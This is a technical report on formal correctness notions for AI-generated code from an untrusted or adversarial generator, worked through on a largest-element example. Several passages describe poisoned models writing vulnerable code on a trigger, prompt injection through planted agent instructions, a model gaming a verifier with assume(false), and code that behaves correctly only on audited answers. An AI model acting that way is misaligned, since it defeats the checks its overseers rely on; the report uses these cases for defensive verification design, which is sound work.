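# Formal correctness specifications for AI-generated code when the generator is unknown or adversarial

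## Programs, specifications and the unknown generator

Formal specification is the practice of stating mathematically what a program must do, so that a person or a machine can prove that a particular program does it. It is nearly as old as the stored-program computer. In his 1949 talk "Checking a Large Routine", Alan Turing proposed that programmers attach definite assertions to a routine, so that someone could check each one separately and conclude from them that the whole routine is correct. Apt and Olderog (2019) tell this history in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* and trace the most influential method of verifying programs to a 1969 article by the computer scientist Tony Hoare.

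AI models write code faster than people can review it, and nobody can predict which program a model will return or vouch for the one it does. With formal verification, a machine checks the code against a specification, so people need to review only the specification (Philipp 2026, *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*). In this report, "generator" means the model together with its prompts and tools. The difficulty is writing the specification and arranging the check so that the result holds even when the generator is careless or hostile.

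### A program as a relation

A state is a function that gives the value of each program variable at one moment. A run starts in one state and, if it finishes, ends in another. For many purposes one can discard the program's text and keep only the pairs (starting state, final state). The program that adds one to x becomes the set of all pairs (x, x + 1). That set is a relation, and Cousot (2023), in *Calculational Design of [In]Correctness Transformational Program Logics by Abstract Interpretation*, derives a family of program logics from relations of this kind. Programs with different texts can have the same relation, so a condition on the relation applies to any text a generator might produce.

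Ordinary pairs of states cannot represent a run that never ends. If one program started in state σ sometimes halts in state τ and sometimes loops forever, and another always halts in τ, both have (σ, τ) as their only pair starting from σ, so the pairs do not distinguish them. *The algebra of non-deterministic programs* (2020) adds an outcome for not halting, usually written ⊥ ("bottom"). The pair (σ, ⊥) belongs to the relation whenever some run from σ can go on forever. A crash needs no extra outcome, because under Cousot's convention it is a final state that holds an error value.

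Hoare's example from 1969 shows ⊥ at work. The program divides x by y, both non-negative integers, by repeated subtraction:

```
r := x; q := 0;
while y ≤ r do r := r − y; q := 1 + q od
```

Starting from x = 17 and y = 5, the program ends with quotient q = 3 and remainder r = 2. If y is 0 instead, it subtracts nothing on each iteration, so the test 0 ≤ r stays true, the loop never ends, and the only outcome is ⊥.

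### Preconditions, postconditions and the largest element

The modern form of Hoare's notation for a claim about a program S is the triple {P} S {Q}. The precondition P is what one may assume before S runs, and the postcondition Q is what must hold when S ends. For the division program, P can be "true", and Q is "x = r + y·q and r < y".

In *Modular Verification of Recursive Programs*, Apt, de Boer and Olderog (2009) define a triple as true if every outcome that S can reach from a state satisfying P is in the set of states satisfying Q. Partial correctness excludes ⊥ from these outcomes, while total correctness includes it. The division triple therefore holds vacuously for y = 0 under partial correctness, since no run ends, but fails under total correctness because ⊥ satisfies no postcondition.

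A smaller task will serve from here on: given a non-empty list of integers, return its largest element. It has a history of its own. Peter Naur verified an Algol 60 program for the greatest element of an array in 1966, three years before Hoare's article, using assertions he called snapshots but no formal proof rules. With a for the list and r for the result, the specification is:

- Precondition: a has at least one element.
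- Postcondition: r is in a, and no element of a exceeds r.

For the list [5, 3, 7], the output 7 meets the postcondition because 7 is in the list and no element exceeds it. The output 5 fails because 7 exceeds it. The output 9 fails because it is not in the list, even though no element exceeds it. The postcondition therefore needs both conditions. Without "r is in a", a program could return a billion for every list of small numbers, and without "no element exceeds r", it could always return the first element.

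The precondition excludes the empty list because no r could satisfy the postcondition for a list with no elements. A program may therefore do anything when given an empty list.

When the program's author may be hostile, the a in the postcondition has to mean the list as it stood at the start. If it meant the list at the end, a program could overwrite the list with [0], return 0, and satisfy the postcondition. So a specification is best treated as a precondition on inputs and a relation that defines the acceptable outputs for each input. For [5, 3, 7], the only acceptable output is 7.

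### Who chooses what

Three different parties make choices before an output appears, and it is easy to run them together.

The generator chooses the program. If asked for a program that finds the largest element of a list, it might return a loop that scans the list and keeps the largest value so far, or a program that sorts a copy of the list and takes the last item. It might also return an incorrect program that takes the last item without sorting.

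The environment is whoever or whatever calls the program and chooses its input. It could be a user, a file, another program or an attacker. A proof may assume nothing about the input beyond the precondition.

And the program itself may leave something open while it runs. Concurrent programs do this constantly, because the result can depend on the order in which a scheduler interleaves their steps. The classic notation for such choices is Edsger Dijkstra's language of guarded commands, in which a program lists several actions, each with a condition, and any action whose condition is true may go next. Apt and Olderog (2023), in *Nondeterminism and Guarded Commands*, go through Dijkstra's own examples, two of which happen to concern maxima. One computes the larger of two numbers:

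```
if x ≥ y → max := x
[] y ≥ x → max := y
fi
```

When x = y, both conditions are true and two runs are possible, though they give the same answer. Dijkstra's other program finds a position at which a function f takes its greatest value, and its runs can give different answers. If f takes the values 5, 7, 7 at positions 0, 1, 2, the program may end with position 1 or position 2, and both are correct. A program written in guarded commands establishes its postcondition only if every possible run does, so a single bad run makes the program incorrect.

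Whether a generator's output varies is independent of whether the programs it writes are deterministic. A language model may return a different program for each request, and each of those programs may be deterministic. It may also return the same program every time, and that program may behave differently between runs because two of its threads race. Running a program repeatedly therefore gives some information about that program's nondeterminism but none about what the generator will write next.

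### Random, unknown and adversarial generators

How much one may assume about the generator's choice makes a large difference to what one can prove.

The mildest assumption is that the generator picks programs at random from a fixed distribution. *GenOS* (Priami, 2026) models code generation this way, assigning each possible program a probability given the specification. Anyone can estimate these probabilities by submitting the same specification many times and counting how often each program appears. But the estimate is good only while the model version, context, sampling settings and tools stay the same, and a provider can change the model without changing its interface.

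A generator is unknown if we assume nothing about how it chooses a program, not even that the choice follows a probability distribution. An adversarial generator knows the specification and the checker, and picks the most damaging program that the checker will accept.

*A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* (Zilberstein, Kozen and colleagues, 2024) represents a fair coin flip as a single distribution, half true and half false, and an adversary's choice between true and false as a set of distributions, one for every probability from 0 to 1. The set includes every probability because the adversary may pick a value outright or toss a coin of any bias. A program containing such a choice is correct only if the postcondition holds for every distribution in the set.

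The order of moves also matters. An adversary trying to match a fair coin succeeds with probability one half if it must commit before the flip, but it can succeed every time if it chooses afterward. An adversarial generator moves last, because the specification and the checker already exist when it picks its program. Suppose the checker wrongly accepts programs containing one odd construction. A model that writes this construction at random, once in a million attempts, may never expose the flaw, but an adversarial generator can exploit it on the first attempt.

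Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler (2026), in *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects*, give three reasons to plan for an adversarial generator: a compromised provider, a poisoned training set, and prompt injection (instructions planted in material the model reads). The last two have been demonstrated. In tests on one class of weakness in *Poison with Style* (2026), a poisoned model wrote vulnerable code for 90.9% of prompts containing the attacker's trigger and 5.8% of other prompts. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes planted instructions that made a coding agent add a long delay to the code it wrote. A model may also have its own aim, such as a passing verdict. Philipp cites one that learned to game a verifier by inserting `assume(false)`, a false assumption from which anything follows.

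None of this requires believing that a given model is malicious. Philipp requires the design to hold if an agent behaves like an adversary rewarded for getting past the check, but he does not assume targeted malice in his agents.

### The guarantee, and what a checker has to do with it

A checker takes a specification and a candidate program and either accepts or rejects the program. Verus, a typical checker, works on programs written in Rust. It translates the program and its specification into logical formulas and passes them to z3, a solver that determines whether any values could make a formula true. Each formula describes, in effect, a way for the program to break its specification. Verus accepts a function if z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for every formula, which means the function has no way to break its specification.

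The guarantee worth having can now be put in one statement:

> For every program S that the checker accepts, every input x that satisfies the precondition, and every outcome y that S can produce from x, the specification allows y for x.

In the guarantee, "every program" covers the generator's choices, "every input" covers the environment's, and "every outcome" covers whatever the program leaves open while it runs. The guarantee includes no probabilities and does not refer to the generator. It therefore applies equally to unknown and adversarial generators, since it covers every accepted program, including the worst one an adversary can get accepted.

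Logicians call a checker sound if it accepts only programs that meet the specification. Priami proves that in AI workflows where only accepted programs can go into use, a sound checker ensures that every program that goes into use satisfies its specification, whatever the generator's distribution and however the workflow repairs rejected attempts. The proof is that a program must be accepted before it goes into use, and acceptance implies that the specification holds, so what happened earlier is irrelevant.

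Compiler research had already reached the same conclusion. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) considers pairing an untrusted compiler with a validator, a second program that compares each translation with its source. If the validator is proved to accept only faithful translations, the pair gives as strong a guarantee as a fully verified compiler, and nobody needs to inspect the untrusted compiler. A language model can replace the compiler in this arrangement, provided that the validator checks the model's code against a specification instead of a source program.

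Soundness alone is easy to achieve. Leroy notes that a compiler that reports an error on every input counts as correct but is useless, and the same is true of a checker that rejects every program. A rejection therefore does not show whether the program is wrong or the checker failed to prove it correct.

Proving that a checker is sound is different from proving that one program is correct. Suppose a checker for the largest-element task runs the candidate only on [5, 3, 7] and accepts if the result is 7. It accepts a correct scanning loop, whose triple is true and can be proved. It also accepts a program that returns the last element, which gives 5 on [7, 3, 5]. The proof about the loop therefore offers no protection if the generator sends a different program next time. A proof that the checker is sound covers every program the generator could send, so it can be finished before the generator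 writes any code.

Soundness also requires much more than one correct proof about a single program. The checker has to be right about every program that anyone could submit, including programs written to fool it. Verus relies on both its translation and z3 for this, and by Philipp's account z3 alone has had dozens of soundness bugs.

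## What partial, total and robust correctness demand of generated code

A checker needs a specification of the acceptable outputs, as well as rules for runs that never end, for inputs outside the precondition, and for untrusted code that runs inside a trusted program. Partial, total and robust correctness set these rules differently, and an adversarial generator will use whatever freedom the chosen notion leaves.

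In the formulas below, ⟦S⟧(σ) is the set of outcomes, possibly including ⊥, that a program S can have when started in state σ. Pre is the set of states satisfying the precondition. R(σ) is the set of final states that the specification allows from σ, and it never contains ⊥.

### Partial correctness

> S is partially correct if, for every σ in Pre, ⟦S⟧(σ) \ {⊥} ⊆ R(σ).

Since the formula ignores ⊥, a run that never ends counts as acceptable, as Verscht, Wáng and Kaminski (2025) point out in *Partial Incorrectness Logic*. Consider this program, in which `skip` does nothing:

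```
while true do skip od
```

Its only outcome from any state is ⊥. Removing ⊥ leaves the empty set, which is contained in every R(σ). The program is therefore partially correct for every task, including sorting, finding the largest element, and even tasks whose postcondition no state can satisfy. A generator can pass any check that requires only partial correctness by submitting this program.

A user would notice that program at once. Partial correctness also accepts a more damaging program that loops forever if the list contains the number 7719 and otherwise scans it correctly. Tests are unlikely to include that number, but an attacker who can get it into a list can freeze the service at will.

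Partial correctness came first because it is easy to work with. Li, Zilberstein and Silva (2024) explain in *Total Outcome Logic* that it let people describe a loop by an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass, while still ruling out undesirable behaviour. Apt and colleagues note that the original correctness proof for the sorting algorithm Quicksort did not consider termination, and they supply the missing part. Without that part, the proof's result would also hold for a sorting procedure that never returned.

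An endless loop can be harmless if the surrounding program can continue without the part that loops. *An Imperative Language for Verified Exact Real-Number Computation* (Bauer, Park and Simpson, 2024) describes a language in which testing whether x < y for real numbers never finishes if they are equal. Its programs evaluate several such tests in parallel and continue as soon as one comes out true. To prove that the whole statement terminates, it is enough to show that each test is partially correct and that at least one succeeds. The same reasoning applies to a generated component that its caller can abandon.

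Definitions of partial correctness differ on whether a program may crash. In the language of Bauer and colleagues, even partial correctness requires every run to be free of errors, because the surrounding program cannot bypass an error as it can an infinite loop. *Program Derivation by Correctness Enhancements* (Diallo, Ghardallou and colleagues, 2016) represents a program that aborts on every input by the empty relation, so the program has no final states and is partially correct for every specification. Anyone who relies on a partial-correctness checker should find out which convention it follows, because under the second, a generator may pass the check with code that crashes instead of looping forever.

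### Total correctness and the empty list

> S is totally correct if, for every σ in Pre, ⟦S⟧(σ) ⊆ R(σ).

Total correctness keeps ⊥ in the set of outcomes, so the empty loop and the program that freezes on 7719 both fail it. The earlier guarantee, which covers every outcome a program can produce, is one of total correctness. Li and colleagues credit the notion to Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli, whose work first appeared as a 1973 Stanford memo, *Axiomatic Approach to Total Correctness of Programs*.

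The formula still covers only starting states in Pre. Hehner (1999), in *Specifications, Programs, and Total Correctness*, makes this visible by writing total correctness as one logical expression. With h for "the computation halts", P for the precondition and Q for the postcondition, it is

> P ⇒ h ∧ Q

An implication is true whenever its left side is false, so any behaviour on the empty list is acceptable in the largest-element task.

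An honest generator might write a program that starts by reading the first element and crashes on an empty list. An adversarial generator can return a program that finds the largest element of every non-empty list and deletes the user's files when the list is empty. If the specification requires a non-empty list, that program is still totally correct. It does damage only if a caller passes it an empty list, which an attacker may be able to cause by submitting a blank form.

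The people who deploy the program can close this gap by proving that no caller ever passes it an empty list, or by widening the precondition to all lists and specifying what the program should do with an empty one. Widening is safer when outsiders supply the input, because the guarantee then no longer depends on what every present and future caller passes.

### Safety, liveness and time

Total correctness requires that every run starting in Pre ends and that none ends in a wrong state. The first requirement is a liveness property, meaning that something good eventually happens. The second is a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens.

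Abate, Blanco and colleagues (2018), in *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction*, give the exact definition of safety. A trace is the finite or infinite sequence of events in a run, and a property π is the set of traces it allows. Then π is a safety property if

> ∀t ∉ π. ∃m ≤ t. ∀t′ ≥ m. t′ ∉ π

In words, every forbidden trace t has a finite beginning m such that every trace t′ that starts with m is also forbidden. A program that returns 5 for the list [5, 3, 7] violates a safety property, and m ends when the program returns 5, because nothing it does afterward can undo the wrong answer.

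Testing cannot establish that a program will never finish, because a program that has run for an hour without an answer may still return one. More generally, no finite beginning of a run can rule out a liveness property such as termination. A test or run-time monitor can catch a wrong answer, but guaranteeing termination requires a proof before the program runs.

Apt and colleagues divide proofs the same way. They first prove {p} S {q} for partial correctness, then prove {p} S {true} for total correctness, and combine the two to prove that {p} S {q} holds for total correctness. Every final state satisfies the postcondition "true", so the second proof deals only with termination, which needs its own techniques.

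Knowing that a program terminates may be of little practical use. Suppose a generated program counts down from 2²⁰⁰ before it scans the list. It always ends with the right answer, so it is totally correct, but at a billion steps a second it would run for far longer than the age of the universe. If an adversarial generator cannot get an endless loop accepted, it can send this program instead.

Hehner calls total correctness "a mistake" for a related reason. In *Abstractions of Time* (1996), he describes it as reducing execution time to a single bit, finite or infinite. He proposes keeping partial correctness and adding a time variable, which the program increases as it runs. Programmers can reason about this variable like any other, and it can measure the duration of each machine instruction or count passes through loops. His example repeatedly halves an integer x, rounding down, until it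 reaches 1. For x ≥ 1, this takes at most log₂ x passes, so 1,000 takes 9. He argues that finding such a bound takes less effort than proving termination and gives more information.

A time bound also turns part of the liveness requirement into a safety requirement. If a program must answer within ten seconds, a run violates this requirement as soon as the tenth second passes without an answer. But if the generator is untrusted, the checker must insert the time increments itself, because the generator could leave them out of the slow part of the program.

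Hehner's argument is convincing when someone is waiting for the program's answer. Total correctness is still useful as a minimum because it rules out infinite loops without requiring a time limit.

### General correctness

Partial correctness discards information about termination, and total correctness discards information about results whenever a run might not end. Consider three programs that start from the list [5, 3, 7]:

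| Behaviour | Outcomes | Outcomes that partial correctness considers | Totally correct for some postcondition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns 7 | {7} | {7} | Yes |
| Returns 7 on some runs, loops on others | {7, ⊥} | {7} | No |
| Always loops | {⊥} | None | No |

Partial correctness cannot distinguish a program that always returns 7 from one that sometimes loops instead. Total correctness can, but it cannot distinguish the second program from one that always loops, because both fail for every postcondition.

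Jacobs and Gries (1985), in *General Correctness*, define a notion that keeps results and termination apart and so distinguishes all three programs. One way to write it uses two sets of starting states, Pre for results and T for termination:

> For every σ in Pre, ⟦S⟧(σ) \ {⊥} ⊆ R(σ); and for every σ in T, ⊥ ∉ ⟦S⟧(σ).

If T is empty, this is partial correctness, and if T equals Pre, it is total correctness. Later researchers kept the same separation in other notation. In *Formalizing Dijkstra*, Harrison (1998) describes each possible outcome of a program as either "Loops" or "Terminates" with a final state. A program terminates from a state if "Loops" is not among its possible outcomes from that state. In *Modal Design Algebra*, Guttmann and Möller (2005) write a program as a pair (a, t), where a represents its transitions and t represents termination.

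A program that searches for a whole-number solution to an equation should never return a wrong solution, and it should halt if a solution exists. If none exists, it may have to search forever. General correctness expresses this by taking Pre to be all equations and T to be those with a solution. It can also require a program not to halt, by making R(σ) empty, which suits a controller that should run until someone switches it off.

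The practical gain is modest, because a partial-correctness triple and a total-correctness triple with different preconditions often have the same effect. Jacobs and Gries wrote that their theory had as yet little bearing on programming practice. They claim mathematical benefits, such as more uniform laws and a strongest postcondition (roughly, the set of states in which a program can end) that remains defined even if the program may not terminate.

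It is useful to record separate verdicts on whether generated code's results are correct and whether it terminates. If the record reads "results proved, termination not proved", an operator knows to run the program under a time limit. A bare rejection would discard a program that may be usable. An adversarial generator can still make the program loop on any input outside T and do anything at all on an input outside both Pre and T.

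### Robustness to exceptional inputs and to rewording

"Robust" has at least three meanings in this area, one concerning the program's inputs, one the model's prompts, and one the code that runs with the program.

Cristian (1984), in *Correct and Robust Programs*, is concerned with inputs. He treats the exception, a signal that a program cannot give its normal result, as part of the specification. A robust program in this sense has specified behaviour for exceptional cases as well as ordinary ones. For the largest-element task, the precondition would become "true" and the specification would have two cases:

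- If a has at least one element, the program returns r, where r is in a and no element of a exceeds r.
- If a is empty, the program raises the exception EmptyList and changes nothing else.

The program that deletes files when given an empty list now violates the specification. Cristian gives sound and complete proof rules for total correctness and robustness in a language with procedures and exception handling. The rules let a person reason about ordinary and exceptional cases separately, so adding the empty list does not require redoing the proof for non-empty lists.

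This kind of robustness covers only the cases the specifier foresaw. If nobody has specified what the code should do when a list is too long for the machine's memory, an adversarial generator may still choose the behaviour.

People who evaluate code-generating models use "robust" differently. They call a model robust if the programs it returns for two prompts with the same meaning are always both correct or both incorrect. This is a property of the generator, so a model can have it while returning the same sabotaged program for every wording. Bounds on failures across equivalent prompts may help with an unknown generator under further assumptions, but robustness of this kind alone is no reason to accept a program.

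### Robust satisfaction: one trusted program, every component

Researchers in computer security use "robust" for a guarantee that holds whatever untrusted code runs alongside a trusted program. "Robust correctness" has this meaning from here on. Let P now stand for a trusted program, C for an untrusted component, and P[C] for the whole program formed by joining them. P robustly satisfies a property φ if

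> ∀C. P[C] ⊨ φ

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". Like the earlier guarantee for accepted programs, the formula makes no assumption about who wrote C or why.

A cryptographic example shows how much the quantifier over C adds. In *Authenticity by Typing for Security Protocols* (2002), Gordon and Jeffrey consider a sender that encrypts messages with a secret key and sends them to a receiver over a public channel. The sender records a "begin" event before sending each message, and the receiver records an "end" event after accepting one. The protocol is safe if every "end" has its own earlier "begin" for the same message.

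The protocol is safe on its own, because neither party duplicates a message. It is not robustly safe, because an opponent can intercept an encrypted message and send two copies without needing the key. The receiver decrypts and accepts both, so the second "end" has no matching "begin".

Gordon and Jeffrey repair it by having the receiver first send a nonce, a random value used only once. The sender includes the nonce in the encrypted message, and the receiver checks it before accepting. A second copy fails because the receiver no longer accepts that nonce. The repaired protocol is safe against any opponent, of any size, written in their model language, the spi-calculus.

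A direct proof of robust safety has to consider all possible opponents, which Gordon and Jeffrey call tricky, so they designed a type system and proved that every protocol that passes its checks is robustly safe. Only the trusted parties have to follow the typing rules, since it would be imprudent to expect an attacker to do so. The theorem does not cover attacks that the spi-calculus cannot express. Proofs about generated code have the same limitation, because "every C" means every component in the chosen model. A proof about components that only return values does not cover one that can also open network connections.

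For the largest-element task, P could be a wrapper that checks C's answer against the postcondition before releasing it. Let φ require that any number P[C] releases is the largest element of the original list. If C returns 5 for [5, 3, 7], P withholds the answer and φ holds. If C loops forever, P releases nothing and φ still holds, because φ is a safety property. P can guarantee an answer only if it can stop C and compute the answer another way.

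P must also protect its own data. If C can write to P's memory, it can again overwrite the list with [0] and return 0, and P will test that answer against the wrong list. Abate and colleagues explain that robustly preserving properties of single traces requires sandboxing C (restricting what it can do) and protecting the trusted program's internal data from tampering. It does not require keeping that data secret, since secrecy depends on comparing several runs and needs stronger protection.

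They also point out that no P can robustly satisfy a property that C can violate by itself. For example, if φ is "the program never makes a dangerous system call", C can violate it whenever C is able to make the call directly. One remedy is to sandbox C so that it cannot make the call. Another is to record whether C or P performed each action and apply φ only to P's actions. Recording gives a weaker guarantee, that C cannot cause P to make the dangerous call. This is usually too weak for generated code, because deleted files are lost whichever part of the program deleted them.

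The language in which C runs matters as well. Abate and colleagues describe a cryptographic library whose source code provably cannot leak a server's private key. After compilation, someone links it with an application written in C or C++, and an attacker who takes over that application can read the key straight from memory. The proof covered components written in the source language, but the attacker used machine code. To carry guarantees across compilation, Abate and colleagues require the following of a compiler, where P↓ is the compiled form of P:

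> If C_S[P] ⊨ π for every source component C_S, then C_T[P↓] ⊨ π for every target component C_T.

They write the context outside the brackets, so C_T[P↓] is the compiled program linked with machine-level code C_T. If this condition holds for every P and every trace property π, then any trace property that P robustly satisfies in the source language still holds when the compiled program is linked with arbitrary machine-level code. Without such a compiler, a proof about P's source code does not justify linking the compiled program with generated native code.

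A system can enforce the condition through the linker, the tool that joins compiled pieces of code. The linker may reject a suspicious component, such as one that fails a type check. This resembles using a checker and limits the quantifier to the components that pass. The linker may also admit any component and put protective barriers around it. The quantifier then ranges over all components, but this requires building and trusting the barriers.

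Robust satisfaction suits an untrusted generator because people can finish the proof before any generated code exists, and the proof remains valid when the provider replaces the model. But P must be able to enforce φ by itself. This is easy for finding the largest element, since checking an answer takes one pass through the list. It is much harder when checking an answer is as difficult as finding it.

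### Relative correctness

Generators often produce programs that are nearly right, and repairing them requires a way to tell whether a new attempt is better than the last. Total correctness does not distinguish between two incorrect attempts. Diallo and colleagues use a comparison called relative correctness.

The competence domain of a deterministic program is the set of inputs on which it satisfies the specification. Treating the program and the specification as relations, the competence domain is dom(R ∩ S), and the comparison is:

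> S′ is more correct than S with respect to R if dom(R ∩ S) ⊆ dom(R ∩ S′).

"More correct" here includes "equally correct". The program that always returns the last element is right only when that element is the largest, so it succeeds on [5, 3, 7] but fails on [7, 3, 5]. A program that returns the larger of the first and last elements succeeds on both lists, and on every other list the last-element program handles. It is therefore strictly more correct, though it still fails on [1, 9, 2]. Some pairs of programs cannot be ranked, such as one that returns the first element and one that returns the last, because each succeeds on lists where the other fails.

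Relative correctness is a weaker requirement than refinement, which requires the new program to meet every specification the old one met. Diallo and colleagues prove that S′ refines S exactly when S′ is more correct than S with respect to every specification. In their example, a program must set x to x + y, where both are natural numbers. One solution is a loop that moves units from y to x until y is 0. Another assigns x + y to x directly. The assignment is just as correct for this task, but it does not refine the loop, because it leaves y unchanged. If a repair process required refinement, every later version would have to set y to 0, even though that is not part of the task.

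They propose building programs this way from the start, beginning with one that aborts on every input and making each version more correct than the last. Every intermediate version can run, and a later step can correct an earlier mistake. They offer analytical arguments but acknowledge that they lack adequate empirical evidence.

Relative correctness is far too weak a test for accepting code from an adversarial generator. Suppose a program should return the largest element of a list, but the current version returns the larger of the first and last elements, so it wrongly gives 2 for [1, 9, 2]. The generator offers a replacement that is correct for every list except [1, 9, 2], for which it returns minus one million. The replacement is strictly more correct than the current program, but it contains an error that the generator's owner can trigger at will.

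The definition for nondeterministic programs adds a condition on wrong outputs, but only for inputs in the old program's competence domain, which here includes inputs on which only some runs succeed. Where the old program always failed, the replacement may fail in any way, including ways that do more harm. Diallo and colleagues also allow stopping once a program is reliable enough. That makes sense when inputs arrive by chance, but an attacker who knows the one bad input can supply it every time. Relative correctness is therefore suited to deciding which failed attempt to repair next, but a program should go into use only after it passes an absolute test.

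### Choosing a notion

The natural default for a generated program that runs by itself is total correctness, with a precondition that covers every input a caller can send. The alternatives are useful in more specific cases.

| Notion | What it excludes | What it permits | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial correctness | Wrong final states on permitted inputs | Endless loops; any behaviour outside the precondition | The caller can stop the program and continue without its answer |
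| Total correctness | Wrong final states and endless loops on permitted inputs | Very long runs; any behaviour outside the precondition | A generated program needs a yes-or-no verdict before use |
| General correctness | Wrong final states on one set of inputs, endless loops on another | Endless loops wherever the specification does not require termination | Some inputs may have no answer, as in an open-ended search |
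| Robustness to exceptional inputs | Unspecified behaviour in the exceptional cases the specification lists | Any behaviour in cases it omits | Outsiders can send empty, malformed or otherwise unusual inputs |
| Stability under rewording | Results that depend on how someone phrases the request | The same wrong or sabotaged program for every phrasing | Comparing models, never accepting a program |
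| Robust satisfaction | Violations of φ with any component in the model | Wrong answers and loops inside the component, if φ still holds | Generated code must run without a proof of its own |
| Relative correctness | Failure on inputs that the earlier program handled correctly | Any wrong output on inputs where the earlier program always failed | Ranking attempts during repair |

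## How to model the generator's choices

Partial and total correctness are defined for a single known program. Before the generator produces a program, there is only a set of candidates, and whether that set is acceptable depends on how the generator is assumed to choose from it. The theory of nondeterministic programs provides three assumptions. A demonic generator chooses a program that violates the specification whenever it can, an angelic one chooses a program that satisfies it whenever it can, and a probabilistic one chooses according to a known distribution.

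### Demonic and angelic choice

Dijkstra's weakest precondition, wp(S, Q), is the largest set of starting states from which the program S is sure to terminate in the postcondition Q. In the notation used for total correctness,

> wp(S, Q) = {σ : ⟦S⟧(σ) ⊆ Q}

Since Q never contains ⊥, a state from which S might loop forever is not in the set.

Now let "S or T" be a program that runs either S or T, without fixing which. Its outcomes from σ are those of S together with those of T. Two sets taken together lie inside Q only if each of them does, which gives the rule for demonic choice:

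> wp(S or T, Q) = wp(S, Q) ∧ wp(T, Q)

If the choice is angelic, one good branch is enough:

> wp(S or T, Q) = wp(S, Q) ∨ wp(T, Q)

For the largest-element task, let S return the first element of the list and T the last. Demonic choice between them is safe on [7, 3, 7], where both are right, but not on [5, 3, 7], where S returns 5. Angelic choice works on both lists. Both kinds of choice fail on [1, 9, 2], because they can select only S or T, and neither returns 9.

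The demonic rule appears as an axiom in Harel and Pratt (1978), *Nondeterminism in Logics of Programs*, which extends dynamic logic. There [α]P means that every final state of program α satisfies P, and ⟨α⟩P means that at least one does. Harel and Pratt describe [α]P as an upper bound on behaviour because it rules out bad final states but doesn't guarantee that α terminates. ⟨α⟩P is a lower bound, since it guarantees only that a good run exists. Protection against hostile code needs an upper bound because a program with a good run can also have any number of bad ones.

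Dijkstra's rule for guarded commands shows where a checker fits in. For two candidates S₁ and S₂ with conditions g₁ and g₂, the rule is

> wp(if g₁ → S₁ [] g₂ → S₂ fi, Q) = (g₁ ∨ g₂) ∧ (g₁ ⇒ wp(S₁, Q)) ∧ (g₂ ⇒ wp(S₂, Q))

Here g₁ means that the checker accepts S₁, and g₂ means that it accepts S₂. A demon may run any accepted candidate, so every accepted candidate must be correct, and rejected ones do not matter. The clause g₁ ∨ g₂ requires the checker to accept at least one candidate. Without it, a checker that rejects everything would satisfy the rule.

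### Searching for a program and accepting one

Someone who asks a model for a solution wants to know whether any program it can produce will work. Someone who is going to run whatever passes the checker needs to know that all such programs work. The two claims differ in their opening quantifier:

> Search: ∃S. ∀x ∈ Pre. ⟦S⟧(x) ⊆ R(x)
>
> Acceptance: ∀S. accepted(S) ⇒ ∀x ∈ Pre. ⟦S⟧(x) ⊆ R(x)

A search needs only one successful attempt, however many fail first, but the acceptance claim is false if even one bad program passes the checker. So a report that a model solved a task in one of its hundred attempts is good evidence about search but no evidence that the checker rejects every bad program.

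The input stays demonic in both claims, because the program must handle every permitted list. For search, S must come before x. If the model receives the list first, it can produce the program "return 7" for [5, 3, 7] and "return 9" for [1, 9, 2]. Each program is correct for its list, but neither finds the largest element of every list. For acceptance, the order makes no difference, because "for every program and every input" means the same as "for every input and every program".

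The guarantee stated earlier is the same for unknown and adversarial generators, so finding out whether a provider is hostile does not change it. The two cases differ in how likely the generator is to send a bad program that the checker accepts. Suppose the checker accepts a thousand programs, one of which is bad. An adversarial generator is certain to send the bad one. An unknown generator sends it with some probability between 0 and 1, which can't be assumed to be one in a thousand because nothing makes the programs equally likely. Repeated sampling can narrow that range for a fixed model, but it doesn't help against an adversarial generator, which can send good programs until a bad one would do the most damage.

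### Who moves first

A coin shows how much the order of moves can matter once probabilities enter. A program flips a fair coin and succeeds if the generator's guess matches the result. To calculate the chance of success, average over the coin and take the minimum over the demon's options. If the demon fixes its guess before the flip, the minimum is over two averages:

> min(½·1 + ½·0, ½·0 + ½·1) = ½

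If it guesses after seeing the flip, the average is over two minimums:

> ½·min(1, 0) + ½·min(0, 1) = 0

Angelic choice takes the maximum instead. A guess made by tossing a separate fair coin has the same chance either way.

| How the guess arises | Chance of a match if fixed before the flip | Chance of a match if made after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonic choice | 1/2 | 0 |
| Angelic choice | 1/2 | 1 |
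| A separate fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Zilberstein and colleagues derive the figure of one half in their logic when the guess comes first. When the flip comes first, they can prove only that some mixture of matches and mismatches occurs, which is true of any program.

Their logic also includes a distributive law that explains the gap. Write X ⊕ₚ Y for a random choice that gives X with probability p and Y otherwise, and Y & Z for a demonic choice. Then

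> X ⊕ₚ (Y & Z) = (X ⊕ₚ Y) & (X ⊕ₚ Z)

The demon chooses after the coin flip on the left and before it on the right, where it picks a plan for what to do if the flip gives it a choice. A demon that sees the flip therefore has four plans: always say heads, always say tails, copy the coin, or say the opposite, which never matches. A demon that guesses without seeing the flip has only the first two.

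A program can behave differently depending on what it reads when it runs, so writing the code before a random choice is made is not enough if the code can read the result. Suppose a wrapper audits half of all answers at random. If the generated code can detect which answers the wrapper will audit, it can return correct answers in those cases and wrong answers in all the others, no matter how early the generator wrote it.

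The same reasoning separates code written before deployment from code generated after the input is known. Suppose a service receives requests drawn at random from a million equally likely lists, and its checker accepts any program that is wrong on at most one list. If the generator writes a single program before deployment, each request fails with probability at most one in a million, even if the generator is adversarial. If itXwrites a new program for each request after reading the list, it can always send one that is wrong on exactly that list, so every request can fail even though every program passes the checker.

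The one-in-a-million figure also holds only if the generator's owner cannot choose the requests. A checker that allows no errors depends on neither condition, which is a strong reason to prefer exact guarantees when a model writes code on demand.

### How a system resolves choices when it runs

"Totally correct" has no single meaning for a program with choices in it. Harel (1981) represents such a program as a tree of possible runs. Each branch point is a choice, and each path ends in a final state, ends in a failure such as division by zero, or goes on forever. Whether the program is sure to give a correct result depends on how a machine explores the tree. Harel singles out four methods. For programs with a bounded number of options at each step, all four require that at least one final state exists and that every final state is correct. They differ in what else they permit:

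| Execution method | Paths that fail | Paths that never end |
|---|---|---|
| Follow one path | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Follow one path, but back up and try another after a failure | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Follow all paths side by side and stop when one ends | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Follow all paths side by side and ignore failures | Permitted | Permitted |

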